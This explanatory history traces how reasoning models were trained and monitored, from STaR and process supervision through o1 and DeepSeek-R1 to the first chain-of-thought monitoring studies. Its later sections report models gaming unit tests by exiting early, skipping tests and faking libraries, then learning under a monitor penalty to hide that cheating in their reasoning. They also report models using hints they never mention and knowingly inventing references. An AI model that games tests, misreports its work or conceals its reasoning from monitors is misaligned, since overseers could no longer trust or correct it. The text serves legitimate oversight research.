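While some researchers tested whether overseers could trust written reasoning, others worked out how to train models to produce more of it. They could reward a model for each good step (process supervision) or only for a correct final answer (outcome supervision). Ought argued for process supervision on safety grounds in April 2022, but developers of reasoning models mostly chose to reward final answers.

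### Keeping whatever reaches the answer

Training a model on worked solutions requires someone to write them. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, had the model write its own. The name stands for "Self-Taught Reasoner", and the method is a loop:

1. Give the model about ten questions with worked reasoning as examples, then thousands of questions to which the researchers have only the answers.
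2. Have it write a rationale and an answer for each one.
3. Discard every rationale that ends in a wrong answer.
4. Fine-tune the original model on the rest.
5. Use the improved model to write the next set of rationales, and repeat until accuracy stops rising.

The loop gives the model no training on questions it gets wrong. For those, the group gave it the right answer as a hint and asked for a rationale leading to it. They then removed the hint and trained on the rationale as if the model had reached the answer unaided. They called this rationalization, an apt name because the model practises justifying an answer it has already received.

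STaR used GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. On a set of commonsense questions, GPT-J scored 36.6% when prompted to reason and 60.0% when fine-tuned to answer directly. With STaR, it scored 68.8% without hints and 72.5% with them, almost matching a version of GPT-3 that was thirty times its size and answered directly.

Discarding rationales that lead to wrong answers is equivalent to giving a reward of one for a right answer and zero for a wrong one. Zelikman and colleagues describe STaR as an approximation to reinforcement learning. The content of the rationale does not affect the reward. The commonsense questions had five options, so a model could get a fifth of them right by guessing, whatever rationale it wrote. Asked what a small dog is likely to be barking up after a squirrel has run home, the model wrote, "Squirrels are not small dogs. Therefore, the answer is tree".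 The answer is correct, so this rationale would pass the filter.

On average, the filter favours useful text, because a rationale that helps the model reach the correct answer is more likely to be kept. Crowdworkers also somewhat preferred the trained model's rationales to those it had written before training. But Zelikman and colleagues point out that a model could settle on an answer immediately for a biased reason and then write an unbiased rationale for it. If the answer is right, the training rewards both the bias and the text that hides it. The researchers thought it "difficult, if not impossible" to ensure that rationales reflect a model's internal processing.

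### One problem, two rewards

In November 2022, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind tested both kinds of supervision on GSM8K, OpenAI's set of grade-school math problems, in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. In one problem, Tyrion changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. How many masks does he use every two days? The right answer is 12. The first solution below, slightly shortened, came from a model trained only on final answers. The second is invented for comparison.

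| Solution | Step | Mark for the step | Mark based on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 × 2 = 6 masks every day | Right | Right |
| First | "there are 2 days in a day", so 6 × 2 = 12 | Wrong | Right |
| Second | 3 × 2 = 6 masks every day | Right | Wrong |
| Second | Two days at 6 masks a day means 6 × 2 masks | Right | Wrong |
| Second | 6 × 2 = 14 | Wrong | Wrong |

Outcome supervision gives every step in a solution the same mark. Here it rewards the claim that a day contains two days and penalises the sensible second step of the other solution. Process supervision penalises that claim and rewards the sensible step.

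To compare the two on a larger scale, the group measured how often a model's final answer was wrong and how often a right answer followed at least one step that people judged to be wrong. Each model wrote 96 solutions per problem. The group picked one either by a vote on the final answer or with the help of a reward model, a second model that scores solutions as OpenAI's earlier verifier did.

| How the model learned | How the group picked a solution | Wrong final answers (%) | Right answers with a wrong step (%) |
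|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating human solutions | Vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| STaR without hints | Vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Imitating human solutions | Reward model trained on answers | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Imitating human solutions | Reward model trained on steps | 14.1 | 3.5 |
| STaR without hints | Reward model trained on answers | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | Reward model trained on answers | 12.7 | 3.4 |
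| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | Reward model trained on steps | 12.9 | 3.8 |

STaR got almost as many answers right as imitation did, and needed only one to four tokens of human input per question instead of hundreds. But 19.8% of its right answers followed faulty reasoning. Such figures for reasoning errors are noisy. STaR's falls to 7.9% if an error counts only when both raters found it, and rises to 31.7% if one rater is enough.

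The reward models trained on answers were surprisingly good at judging steps. Their predictions matched people's step labels 85% of the time, but matched the correctness of the final answer, which they were trained to predict, only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspected that recognising a correct step is easier for a model than working out the answer. This would explain why reinforcement learning produced about equally sound reasoning with either kind of reward model.

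They warned that this might not hold outside maths, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers. In other work, bad behaviour can improve the measured outcome. For example, an assistant might get higher satisfaction ratings by manipulating its users, so a reward model trained on those ratings could learn to reward manipulation.

### Labelling 800,000 steps

The DeepMind group had step labels for only 1,560 solutions. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, May 2023) used 800,000 step labels covering 75,000 solutions to competition problems from MATH. A version of GPT-4 wrote the solutions. People marked steps as positive if they were correct and made progress, neutral if they were correct but made no progress, and negative otherwise. For most of the data, they stopped at the first negative step. They could see the correct final answer but no reference solution.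 The researchers mainly gave them wrong solutions that the current reward model rated highly, since these exposed its mistakes.

A reward model learned from these labels to estimate the probability that each step was correct. Multiplying the probabilities gives a score for the whole solution. A ten-step solution with every step at 98% scores 0.82, and changing one step to 10% lowers the score to 0.08. The reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems, choosing from up to 1,860 solutions per problem.

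The group also tested the reward models on 234 questions from recent exams in maths, physics and chemistry, with 100 solutions to each. The reward model trained on steps picked a correct solution for 72.9% of the questions, compared with 63.8% for the one trained on answers and 61.3% for a majority vote.

This comparison was unfair because the two reward models had learned from different sets of solutions. Lightman and colleagues therefore trained smaller reward models, all on the same solutions, using labels from their large reward model instead of from humans. Step labels worked better than answer labels at every quantity of data. A few step labels worked about as well as many answer labels, which may be why DeepMind had found so little difference in final answers.

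Lightman and colleagues also argued that process supervision benefits alignment because it encourages reasoning people can follow and "directly rewards an aligned chain-of-thought". Safer methods can make a system less capable, a loss known as an alignment tax, and developers under commercial pressure may refuse to adopt them. In this work, process supervision was also the more accurate method, so the group called its alignment tax negative. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), which announced the work, qualified this claim with "at least in the math domain".

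The experiments support the claim about accuracy much better than the claim about safety. A LessWrong post sharing the announcement, also titled *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, objected that the experiments tested capabilities and addressed safety only by analogy. The reward model only chose between finished solutions. The group deliberately did not use it to train the model that wrote them, so they had no evidence about how step rewards would change that model's reasoning. Their labellers also judged whether the maths was right, which is little evidence of whether the text gave the model's real reasons.

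### What each reward does to the text

Uesato and colleagues made a safety argument similar to Ought's, about an assistant that deals with the same users repeatedly. If developers reward the assistant for users' total satisfaction, it could earn more reward by nudging them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people rate each action by itself, the assistant gains nothing when those preferences change later. Developers who reward outcomes can penalise the manipulation they notice, but they leave subtler kinds unpenalised.

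However, raters see only the text, so a model can get full marks for every step by describing a more respectable method than the one it used. If raters also penalise signs of bad intentions, the model can score higher by leaving those signs out, as Lanham had warned. This hardly matters in grade-school maths, where a model has no reason to misreport its reasoning. Process supervision also needs raters who understand the work. A program can score a chip design by its size and power consumption, but judging each decision in the design takes an expert.

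Outcome supervision doesn't reward a model for making its reasoning look good, but it also lets the text drift away from readable language. Zelikman's group saw an early sign of this drift when they sampled their model's tokens more randomly. The model more often reached right answers through wrong reasoning, and after training on these, its scratchpads for addition began to "diverge into meaninglessness". Its accuracy also stopped improving. Drift that leaves accuracy intact is more worrying for an overseer, because developers have less reason to correct it.

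Drift still seems a smaller problem for an overseer than reasoning that a model has learned to write for its graders. A reader can usually tell when text has stopped making sense, though not when familiar words have taken on a new meaning. Reasoning written for graders may show no such sign.

### Why developers rewarded answers

Developers had practical reasons for their choice, starting with cost. A program can check a final number or run a piece of code almost for free, while OpenAI had needed hundreds of thousands of human judgements for maths alone. Those judgements might also be less useful for harder problems. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that existing step-based reward models typically do poorly on maths harder than GSM8K and MATH. As models improved, developers would have had to keep collecting judgements on harder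 problems from people qualified to make them.

A reward model is also riskier to train against than to use for picking solutions. During long reinforcement learning, a model has thousands of chances to produce text that the reward model wrongly scores highly. When the Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1, its reasoning model of January 2025, it used fixed rules instead of reward models to check answers on reasoning tasks. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that the company had found reward models open to reward hacking, whether they judged steps or outcomes, and that retraining them took a lot of resources.

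DeepSeek had tried rewarding steps early in R1's development. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises the company's reasons for giving up. Individual steps are hard to define in general reasoning, and their correctness is hard to judge. Using a model as the judge "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and requires extra work to keep retraining it.

One company's failed attempt with its own methods doesn't justify the word "inevitably." But *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes the same weakness. It argues that using a learned model to judge steps makes the reward opaque and open to gaming again, problems that developers had avoided by checking answers with a program.

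DeepSeek also suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit a model, and wanted it free to find better ones. OpenAI's researchers had argued that process supervision is safer because it keeps a model close to reasoning people endorse, but DeepSeek saw that closeness as a reason to avoid it.

In a later stage of training, however, the company used two reward models. The helpfulness model scored only the final summary, to limit interference with the reasoning, but the harmlessness model scored both the summary and the reasoning. This put some pressure on R1's chain of thought to look harmless, even though its maths was scored by the answer.

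Researchers have since made step labels much cheaper. *LeanPRM* (2026) takes them from proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. It also describes an earlier method, Math-Shepherd, which has a model continue from a given step many times and rates the step by how often the continuations reach the right answer. Math-Shepherd needs no human labels, but it also loses the human endorsement that the safety argument relied on. A step claiming that there are two days in a day could get a high rating if the model's continuations still reached the correct answer, 12.

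## OpenAI o1 and DeepSeek-R1: reasoning trained by reinforcement learning

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before answering. ChatGPT users could try an early version, o1-preview, the same day. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the training taught o1 to correct its own mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones and try another approach when one failed. The announcement gave few details of the method, and outsiders learned much more about such training four months later, when DeepSeek published R1.

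### Better answers from longer thinking

OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, its best model until then. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly in a single attempt. The row for Codeforces, a programming contest site, instead gives each model's percentile among human competitors.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths for strong high-school students (AIME 2024) | 9.3 | 44.6 | 74.4 |
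| Competition problems from MATH | 60.3 | 85.5 | 94.8 |
| Programming contests (Codeforces) | 11 | 62 | 89 |
| PhD-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 50.6 | 73.3 | 77.3 |
| Exams in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 88.0 | 92.3 | 90.8 |

Older techniques for choosing among many attempts still improved o1's results. On AIME, o1 scored 83% with a majority vote over 64 answers to each question, and 93% when a scoring model chose from 1,000 attempts. In blind comparisons, people strongly preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o for maths, code and data analysis, but not for some language tasks. OpenAI has since retired o1-preview and lists o1 as deprecated.

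OpenAI also reported that accuracy on AIME rose smoothly with the amount of computation used for training and, separately, for thinking. It plotted computation on a logarithmic scale, so each equal gain in accuracy took more computation than the last. Anthropic's *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025) describes a similar pattern for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose accuracy on maths questions rose with the logarithm of the number of thinking tokens it was allowed. These results gave developers a strong reason to make models write more.

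### Why OpenAI hid the text

Users could not read o1's reasoning. ChatGPT instead showed them a summary of it written by a model, and OpenAI trained o1 to repeat in its answer any useful ideas from the reasoning.

OpenAI said it hid o1's raw chain of thought from users partly for safety. If the chain of thought was faithful and legible, the company could use it to "read the mind" of the model and might one day check it for signs that the model was manipulating a user. That would only work if the model could express its thoughts freely, so OpenAI said it could not train "any policy compliance or user preferences" onto the reasoning. Reasoning without such training might contain objectionable content, which OpenAI did not want to show users. The company also cited user experience and competitive advantage.

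Lanham had left open how much training on the reasoning was safe. OpenAI had now publicly committed to a strict rule, at least for o1.

The argument supports leaving the reasoning untrained much better than it supports hiding it, because a company can monitor text that its users also see. Still, a company that displays the reasoning will get complaints about it and may want to tidy it up through training. Competition is a simpler reason to hide it. A good chain of thought is valuable training material for rivals, as DeepSeek later showed by fine-tuning small open models on reasoning from one of its own larger models.

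Another passage in the announcement seems to conflict with the rule. OpenAI wrote that it had integrated its policies for model behaviour into the chain of thought by teaching the model its safety rules and how to reason about them. This seems to have made the model harder to trick into giving harmful answers. On one test of such tricks, where higher is safer, GPT-4o scored 0.22 and o1-preview scored 0.84. Perhaps OpenAI taught the rules with worked examples and then didn't apply rewards to the reasoning, but it doesn't explain this in the announcement. The difference matters for monitoring, because a model trained to recite rules may write reassuring text out of habit.

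The decision also shut out most researchers studying written reasoning. Earlier tests of faithfulness had depended on reading or editing the reasoning, and outside researchers could do neither with o1, just as the reasoning became long and important enough to be worth studying. Willison complained in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* that developers had to pay for reasoning tokens they could not see. Futurism reported that users who tried to access the reasoning received emails accusing them of "attempting to circumvent safeguards" and threatening to cut off their access to the model.

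### A first scan for deception

OpenAI could still read the full chains of thought, and its system card, the safety report that accompanied the model, described an early attempt to make use of them. According to Gizmodo, the company examined 100,000 ChatGPT conversations with o1-preview and found about 800 incorrect answers. This is presumably the number the scan picked out, since 100,000 conversations would almost certainly contain more mistakes. In roughly a third of these cases, or about 0.3% of all the conversations, the chain of thought indicated that the answer was wrong, but the model gave it anyway.

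Most of these cases involved requests for references. Without a web search, o1-preview could not check whether an article or book existed, so it made up plausible ones. A reader could not tell from the answer whether the model had misremembered a reference or knowingly made it up, but the reasoning could show which had happened. Lanham had hoped to get this kind of information from written reasoning.

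The scan could only find deception that the model had put into words. It would miss unstated reasons like those in Turpin's experiments, so the true rate could have been higher. The deception it found was also mostly minor dishonesty by a chatbot that lacked a source, which is weak evidence of how a model would write if it had something serious to hide.

### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1 and an experimental predecessor with much simpler training, R1-Zero. To make R1-Zero, DeepSeek began with a model of 671 billion parameters that had learned only to predict text. Developers usually fine-tune such a model on worked solutions before reinforcement learning, but DeepSeek skipped this stage. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, solutions written by people often leave out the moments when the writer stops to reflect or check a step.

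The training then repeated a short cycle:

1. Give the model 32 questions, with an instruction to write its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another.
2. Have it write 16 responses to each question.
3. Score each response with a program. It earns one reward for a correct answer and another for using the markers properly.
4. Compare each response with the other 15 to the same question.
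5. Adjust the weights so that the better responses become more probable and the worse ones less so.

The questions came from maths, programming, science and logic. For maths, the program compared the final answer with the known one, and for code it ran a set of tests. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check automatically.

The comparison in the fourth step is the heart of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that DeepSeek had introduced a year earlier in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). If the G responses to a question earn rewards r<sub>1</sub> to r<sub>G</sub>, the score, or advantage, of response i is:

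A<sub>i</sub> = (r<sub>i</sub> − mean(r<sub>1</sub>, …, r<sub>G</sub>)) / std(r<sub>1</sub>, …, r<sub>G</sub>)

Here, "mean" is the average reward and "std" is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards are spread. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and all 16 responses use the markers properly. The formula then gives these scores:

| Correct responses out of 16 | Score of each correct response | Score of each wrong response |
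|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |

A rare success on a hard question therefore changes the weights more than another success on an easy one. If all 16 responses earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from comparing them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that developers using GRPO often sample far more responses per question than with other methods, because a response's score depends entirely on how it compares with the others.

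GRPO replaced proximal policy optimization, a more compute-intensive method that trains a second network, usually about as large as the model, to predict the final reward from an unfinished response. DeepSeek found this prediction especially hard for long chains of thought, because the model may later take back what it has written.

Every token in a response received the score given to the whole response, as is usual with outcome supervision. Apart from the markers, no part of the reward was based on how the reasoning was written.

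GRPO also subtracts a penalty when the model's output probabilities move away from those of a reference copy, which normally keeps a model's writing close to how it was before training. DeepSeek gave this penalty a small weight and replaced the reference copy with the latest version of the model every 400 steps. Over a run of 10,400 steps, the penalty limited how fast R1-Zero's writing could change but did little to keep it near its starting point.

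### Learning to say "wait"

R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking a vote among many answers raised it to 86.7%. Its responses grew steadily longer during training, to hundreds and then thousands of tokens. The training did not reward length, but longer reasoning led to correct answers more often.

The style of the reasoning changed too. DeepSeek counted words such as "mistake", "however" and "check" and found five to seven times as many as at the start of training. The word "wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. In one example, an intermediate version stopped partway through solving an equation with nested square roots and wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then started again from the original equation.

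*DeepSeek-R1* presents this as the model discovering reflection by itself, but the evidence is mixed. Some of the rise in reflective words may come from longer responses. DeepSeek also raised the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, close to when the model began using "wait" much more often, and both length and accuracy jumped then. The base model had probably seen this sort of self-correction before, since DeepSeek acknowledges that the model's training text included many reasoning traces and that some web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. Reinforcement learning may mostly have strengthened a habit the model already had.

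That would help an overseer, because habits learned from human text come in a form people can read. A sentence that begins with "wait" can also mark where the model changed its mind, but a model can write "wait" without changing its mind, and counting the word doesn't distinguish the two cases.

### Two languages in one chain of thought

R1-Zero's chains of thought were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek attributed the mixing to the base model's training text, which was mostly in those two languages.

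DeepSeek wanted a model that people would enjoy using, so it built R1 in stages. It sampled solutions from R1-Zero, kept those that were correct and reasonably readable, and had people rewrite some of them in a natural, conversational style. Another model, told to translate the thinking into the language of the question, then rewrote more solutions in the same style, and people checked the results. The table shows the models' percentage scores after each stage. CNMO is a Chinese maths olympiad.

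| Model | Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | CNMO 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 75.8 | 88.1 |
| First stage of R1 | Base model fine-tuned on thousands of rewritten examples | 59.0 | 66.1 | 58.0 |
| Second stage | Reinforcement learning, with a reward for using one language | 74.0 | 70.7 | 73.9 |
| Third stage | Fine-tuning on about 600,000 reasoning samples and 200,000 others | 78.1 | 71.2 | 77.3 |
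| R1 | More reinforcement learning, now also for helpfulness and harmlessness | 79.8 | 71.5 | 78.8 |

R1 roughly matched the version of o1 that OpenAI released in December 2024, which scored 79.2% on AIME and 75.7% on GPQA Diamond. R1-Zero, whose reasoning was harder to read, beat R1 on two of the three tests. This might be the "legibility penalty" that a commenter on Lanham's proposal had predicted, but the two models' training differed in too many ways to be sure.

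DeepSeek tested one of those differences, the language-consistency reward, separately. This reward is the share of words in the chain of thought that belong to the target language. If the model writes 1,000 words about an English question and 900 of them are English, it gets 0.9, which is added to its reward for the answer. When DeepSeek trained a smaller, seven-billion-parameter model without this reward, the model mixed languages more and more as training went on, but with the reward its language stayed consistent. The reward left the model's maths scores about the same and slightly lowered its coding scores. DeepSeek used it anyway because people prefer text they can read.

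These results partly support the 2022 prediction that rewarding correct conclusions would move a model's reasoning away from ordinary language. The drift grew with training, and DeepSeek had to intervene to stop it, but it was mild. Someone who knows both English and Chinese can read a mixture of the two, and removing the mixing reduced performance only slightly, which suggests that the model gained little from it. The commenter had expected something worse, a denser language that packed more into each token, but DeepSeek did not report one.

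The commenter also foresaw the remedy's weakness, which is that the reward counts English words without checking what they mean. R1 also sounds more human partly because of a product decision. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, while R1 writes "I" more often because DeepSeek trained it on examples written that way. DeepSeek cautions that this vivid style may lead users to trust the model more than they should.

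### Who could read the reasoning

DeepSeek released R1's weights under a licence that lets anyone use them. People who run the model on their own computers can see every token it writes, and they can cut the reasoning short or insert a mistake, as Lanham's group had done with Anthropic's models. DeepSeek can't withdraw this access, because other people already have copies of the weights.

In February 2025, Anthropic decided to show users the raw reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its first model with an optional extended thinking mode. It thought that readable reasoning would help users check answers, and said its researchers had found signs of deception by comparing a model's reasoning with its answers. Like OpenAI, Anthropic left the reasoning out of some of its training, in this case the training that gives Claude its character. Unlike OpenAI, it still showed the reasoning to users, and warned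 them that it might sound detached and contain half-baked or mistaken ideas.

Anthropic acknowledged the drawbacks. Its research suggested that models "very often make decisions based on factors that they don’t explicitly discuss", so monitoring their thinking could not support strong arguments that they were safe. Attackers might study the reasoning to find ways around the model's safeguards. More speculatively, a model that learned in training that people would see its thoughts might start to hide some of them. Anthropic encrypted the rare passages that seemed dangerous and called the feature a research preview. In the model's system card, it said it might change its approach in later models.

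For the Claude 4 models, later in 2025, a smaller model condensed the longest chains of thought, though users could still read most chains in full. Anthropic's current developer guide, *Thinking*, states that no setting returns the raw text any more and gives preventing misuse as a reason. Developers can get a summary written by a different model, but on the newest models they must request it. They also receive an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which they cannot read but must send back in some conversations. Some models may refuse if users ask them to write out their internal reasoning in the answer.

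OpenAI's own staff are still the main readers of its models' raw reasoning. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* describes how staff used this reasoning in 2026 to investigate an attack by hundreds of the company's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let METR conduct its own limited inquiry. Of the three developers, only DeepSeek gave the public lasting access to a reasoning model's raw text, by giving away the model.

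### Why the 2022 idea became practical

Lanham's proposal depended on developers building competitive models that reasoned in text, but for two years chain of thought remained mostly a prompting technique that helped with maths. With o1, a leading company made written reasoning the main way to improve its best model. OpenAI therefore did not have to accept a less capable system for the sake of oversight. Joshua Saxe, a former AI security lead at Meta, told The Wall Street Journal that people in the field saw this as "a happy coincidence that we want to hang onto".

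The new models were also easier to monitor in practice. They wrote out their reasoning on every hard problem without being asked, in a separate block that a program could pass to a monitor before the user saw anything. In 2023, Naihin's group had to invent most of the bad behaviour for its monitor to catch, but OpenAI reported cases of reward hacking in its tests of o1.

This was true for OpenAI as soon as it had o1. Most other researchers had to wait for R1, which gave them a strong reasoning model they could read and edit, along with smaller versions that ran on modest hardware. The Stanford AI Lab counts about 30 papers that used the term "CoT monitoring" within a year after it first appeared in March 2025.

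OpenAI's case for monitoring a model through its reasoning depended on that reasoning being faithful and legible, and neither was guaranteed. R1-Zero had shown that reasoning could become less legible when training didn't reward legibility. Anthropic had warned that even a model whose thinking anyone could read might be influenced by factors it didn't mention.

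## The first experiments in monitoring reasoning models, 2025

When OpenAI announced o1, it said it might one day check the model's reasoning for signs of manipulation. Six months later, in March 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues reported in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that OpenAI was already reading a newer model's reasoning during training and had caught the model cheating.

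### Cheating on the tests

The newer model belonged to the same family as o1 and o3-mini and was better than both at hard reasoning. It was learning to program through reinforcement learning. In each task, it received the code of a small software project and had to add a feature. The reward depended on unit tests, short programs that check whether code behaves as it should.

The model found two ways to pass such tests without writing the feature, and they worked in nearly every task. It could exploit a bug to end the program before all the tests had run, or make its own code raise a signal that makes the testing software skip a test. In one case, the model wrote in its chain of thought that writing the whole feature would be hard, that ending the program early would avoid any errors, and that "This is unnatural but tests might pass". The tests passed, and the model received its reward.

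The monitor was GPT-4o, a weaker model with no special training for the job. The group told it that the work was a student's and asked whether the student had tried to hack the tests. One version of the monitor received only the monitored model's actions and outputs, while another also received its reasoning. Both tricks leave recognisable text in the code, so the group could find them with a simple search and count how many each monitor had caught.

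| Monitor | Reads the reasoning? | Early exits caught (%) | Skipped tests caught (%) | Both tricks together (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 40 | 80 | 60 |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 93 | 97 | 95 |
| GPT-4o mini | Yes | 17 | 6 | 12 |

The monitor missed 40% of the cheating without the reasoning and 5% with it. When it read the reasoning, about 77% of its flags matched one of the two tricks. Some of the other flags may also have been right, because it was checking for any kind of cheating. GPT-4o mini did much worse, partly because it often failed to give a verdict.

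This was much better evidence than Naihin's group had in 2023, because the cheating was real and the comparison showed how much the reasoning added. But the two tricks were so common that people would soon have noticed them without the monitor. The researchers noticed the early exits at about the same time as the monitor flagged them.

The monitor was more useful for rarer tricks that nobody had thought to search for. In one task, the model found a compiled copy of the correct solution left there by mistake, converted it back into readable code and copied it. In another, it wrote a fake version of pandas, a widely used data library, and replaced 19 other files with stand-ins until the tests passed. Baker and colleagues say they found few hacks that the monitor had not flagged, though they had not searched systematically.

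Some of the monitor's failures were errors of judgement. It detected one early exit but judged it acceptable because the model had also written some working code. The monitor was also less effective against simple tricks, such as formatting or phrases that a model has learned will fool a reward model, because a model can use these without mentioning them in its written reasoning.

### Penalising bad thoughts

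If a monitor can recognise cheating, developers will be tempted to penalise whatever it flags. Lanham had warned in 2022 that this might teach a model to hide its reasoning, and Baker's group tested that warning on a less advanced model. They used similar programming tasks, but the model was able to edit the tests, although they told it not to. A solution counted as cheating if it passed the edited tests but failed the original ones. GPT-4o again served as the monitor, this time reading only the reasoning.

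The group trained the model in two ways. In one, it earned a reward for passing the tests. In the other, it also had to avoid being flagged by the monitor.

| | Reward for passing the tests | Reward for passing without a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine solutions | Fewer | More |
| Cheating | Rose steadily | Less common, but still frequent |
| Reasoning before cheating | Openly described the plan | Discussed plausible repairs |
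| Cheating caught by the monitor | Nearly all | Almost none |

In a typical case from the second column, the model considered a few strategies and some files to examine, then changed a test so it would pass. Baker and colleagues called this obfuscated reward hacking.

The penalty had improved the model by the usual measures, since it solved more tasks honestly and cheated less. But a developer who relied on the monitor would have thought the model had stopped cheating altogether.

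Early in training, the penalty produced more genuine solutions and no more cheating than before. A developer might therefore hope to stop before the model learns to hide its intent, but it is difficult to know when that is. Baker's group could tell because they had designed tasks where they could detect cheating separately. Developers often have no such check on real work, which is why they want a monitor.

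The group also tried using the monitor only to reject finished work, letting each version of the model submit up to 32 solutions until the monitor accepted one. Midway through training, the version without the penalty often had all 32 rejected, which is inconvenient but alerts the developer to a problem. The penalised version could always get a solution accepted, but from about a quarter of the way through training, more and more of the accepted solutions were cheats.

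Baker's group advised developers not to put strong training pressure on the chain of thought, even if the resulting model is less capable or more expensive. They called this tradeoff a "monitorability tax". OpenAI had stated a similar rule for o1, and now there was experimental evidence for it.

The advice also complicated the older case for process supervision. In 2023, OpenAI's researchers had argued that rewarding each step encourages reasoning that people endorse. Baker had co-authored that work, but the new paper argued for keeping some outcome supervision so that models could reason freely. The paper did not directly refute Ought's version, which ruled out training on results altogether, because its model was still rewarded for passing the tests. That reward gave the model a reason to cheat, and the penalty gave it a reason not to mention the cheating.

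The hidden cheating was very simple, which limits how much the experiment can show. A complicated hack that a model has to plan in writing may be harder to hide. A monitor that saw the model's actions could also have caught the edited tests. Baker and colleagues expected that future models would be able to do more without readable reasoning.

The group also worried about weaker pressures on the written reasoning. Penalising long reasoning could push more of it into the network's internal activations. If users rate answers after seeing a summary of the reasoning, their preferences may also affect the reasoning. Even fixing the faults that a monitor finds could favour hacks it can't find, though the group had seen no evidence of this.

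### Hints that go unmentioned

Anthropic's results that spring were less encouraging. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues tested reasoning models much as Turpin's group had tested earlier models. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and, when a model switched to the suggested option, checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. Some hints gave a Stanford professor's opinion, while others put the answer in data attached to the question or in the code of a supposed grading program.

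Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where the model had used one, and DeepSeek R1's did so in 39%. *Reasoning for No Reason*, a news article on the study, reports that hints swayed the models, which frequently left them out of their chains of thought. Anyone relying on Claude's visible reasoning for a full explanation would usually have missed the hint.

Chen's group also tested whether more reinforcement learning, with rewards based only on the final answers, would make models mention hints more often. It did at first, but the improvement levelled off while the models still failed to mention most hints.

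In a more worrying test, of reward hacking, the group trained a model on questions where a hint pointed to a wrong answer and choosing that answer earned the reward. The model learned to choose it on more than 99% of prompts. In five of the six sets of questions, its reasoning mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time, although nobody had penalised the model for mentioning it.

OpenAI's model, by contrast, had written "Let's hack" in its chain of thought. The difficulty of the task probably explains part of the difference, because a model can copy an option from a hint without any planning, while faking a software library takes many steps. But difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because in Baker's second experiment the unpenalised model openly described cheating that was just as simple as the cheating the penalised model later hid. It seems to have written this reasoning out of habit,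 and training can remove such reasoning more easily than reasoning the model needs to complete the task.

### When the model needs the text

In August 2025, METR argued that people were drawing too strong a conclusion from findings like Anthropic's. Its researchers, who by then included Lanham, agreed that a chain of thought can't be taken at face value, but they wanted to know whether it contained enough information for monitoring.

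METR first looked for problems in the hint test that Anthropic had used in the Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 system cards. In that test, the hint gave the right answer. A model that gets a question right only after receiving a hint may have guessed better the second time. METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 198 science questions twice, without any hints. It got 52 wrong the first time, and 16 of those right the second time. Chen's group had corrected for random guessing in its later work, but METR pointed out that a model can rule out one or two options and guess among the rest.

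To avoid this, METR used difficult maths problems with whole-number answers, and kept only those that a model had failed in all ten attempts. It also suspected that the hints were too easy. When METR asked models to answer immediately, without writing any reasoning, they could reliably read the answer from each of the three hints it had copied from Anthropic, so they had no need to write about the hints.

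METR therefore prepared 131 clues, some of them much harder. One gave the answer as the number of characters in a line of Latin, plus 4,002. METR collected 21,272 attempts in which a model used a clue that it couldn't have understood without working it out in writing. Only three were plausible cases of the reasoning neither mentioning the clue nor showing the main steps of working it out. Even those three might have been misclassified attempts in which the model solved the problem without the clue.

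METR's standard was looser than Anthropic's. METR accepted reasoning that showed the steps from the clue to the answer, as in the toy example where a model attributes its arithmetic to a dream. Under Anthropic's stricter standard, which required models to mention the clue, they were unreliable even with hard clues. METR and Anthropic disagreed more about how much of a model's written reasoning an overseer needs than about what models write.

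For monitoring, the looser standard seems better. The o3 monitor described earlier caught clue use about as reliably with the easiest clues as with the others, even though the reasoning was often unfaithful with the easiest ones. METR's and Google DeepMind's tests that year also suggested that models struggled to evade a monitor when they needed to reason in writing, though METR warned that its results did not prove evasion impossible. METR's *June August 2025 Progress Report* (2025) concluded that automated monitoring detects complex reasoning more reliably than simple reasoning.

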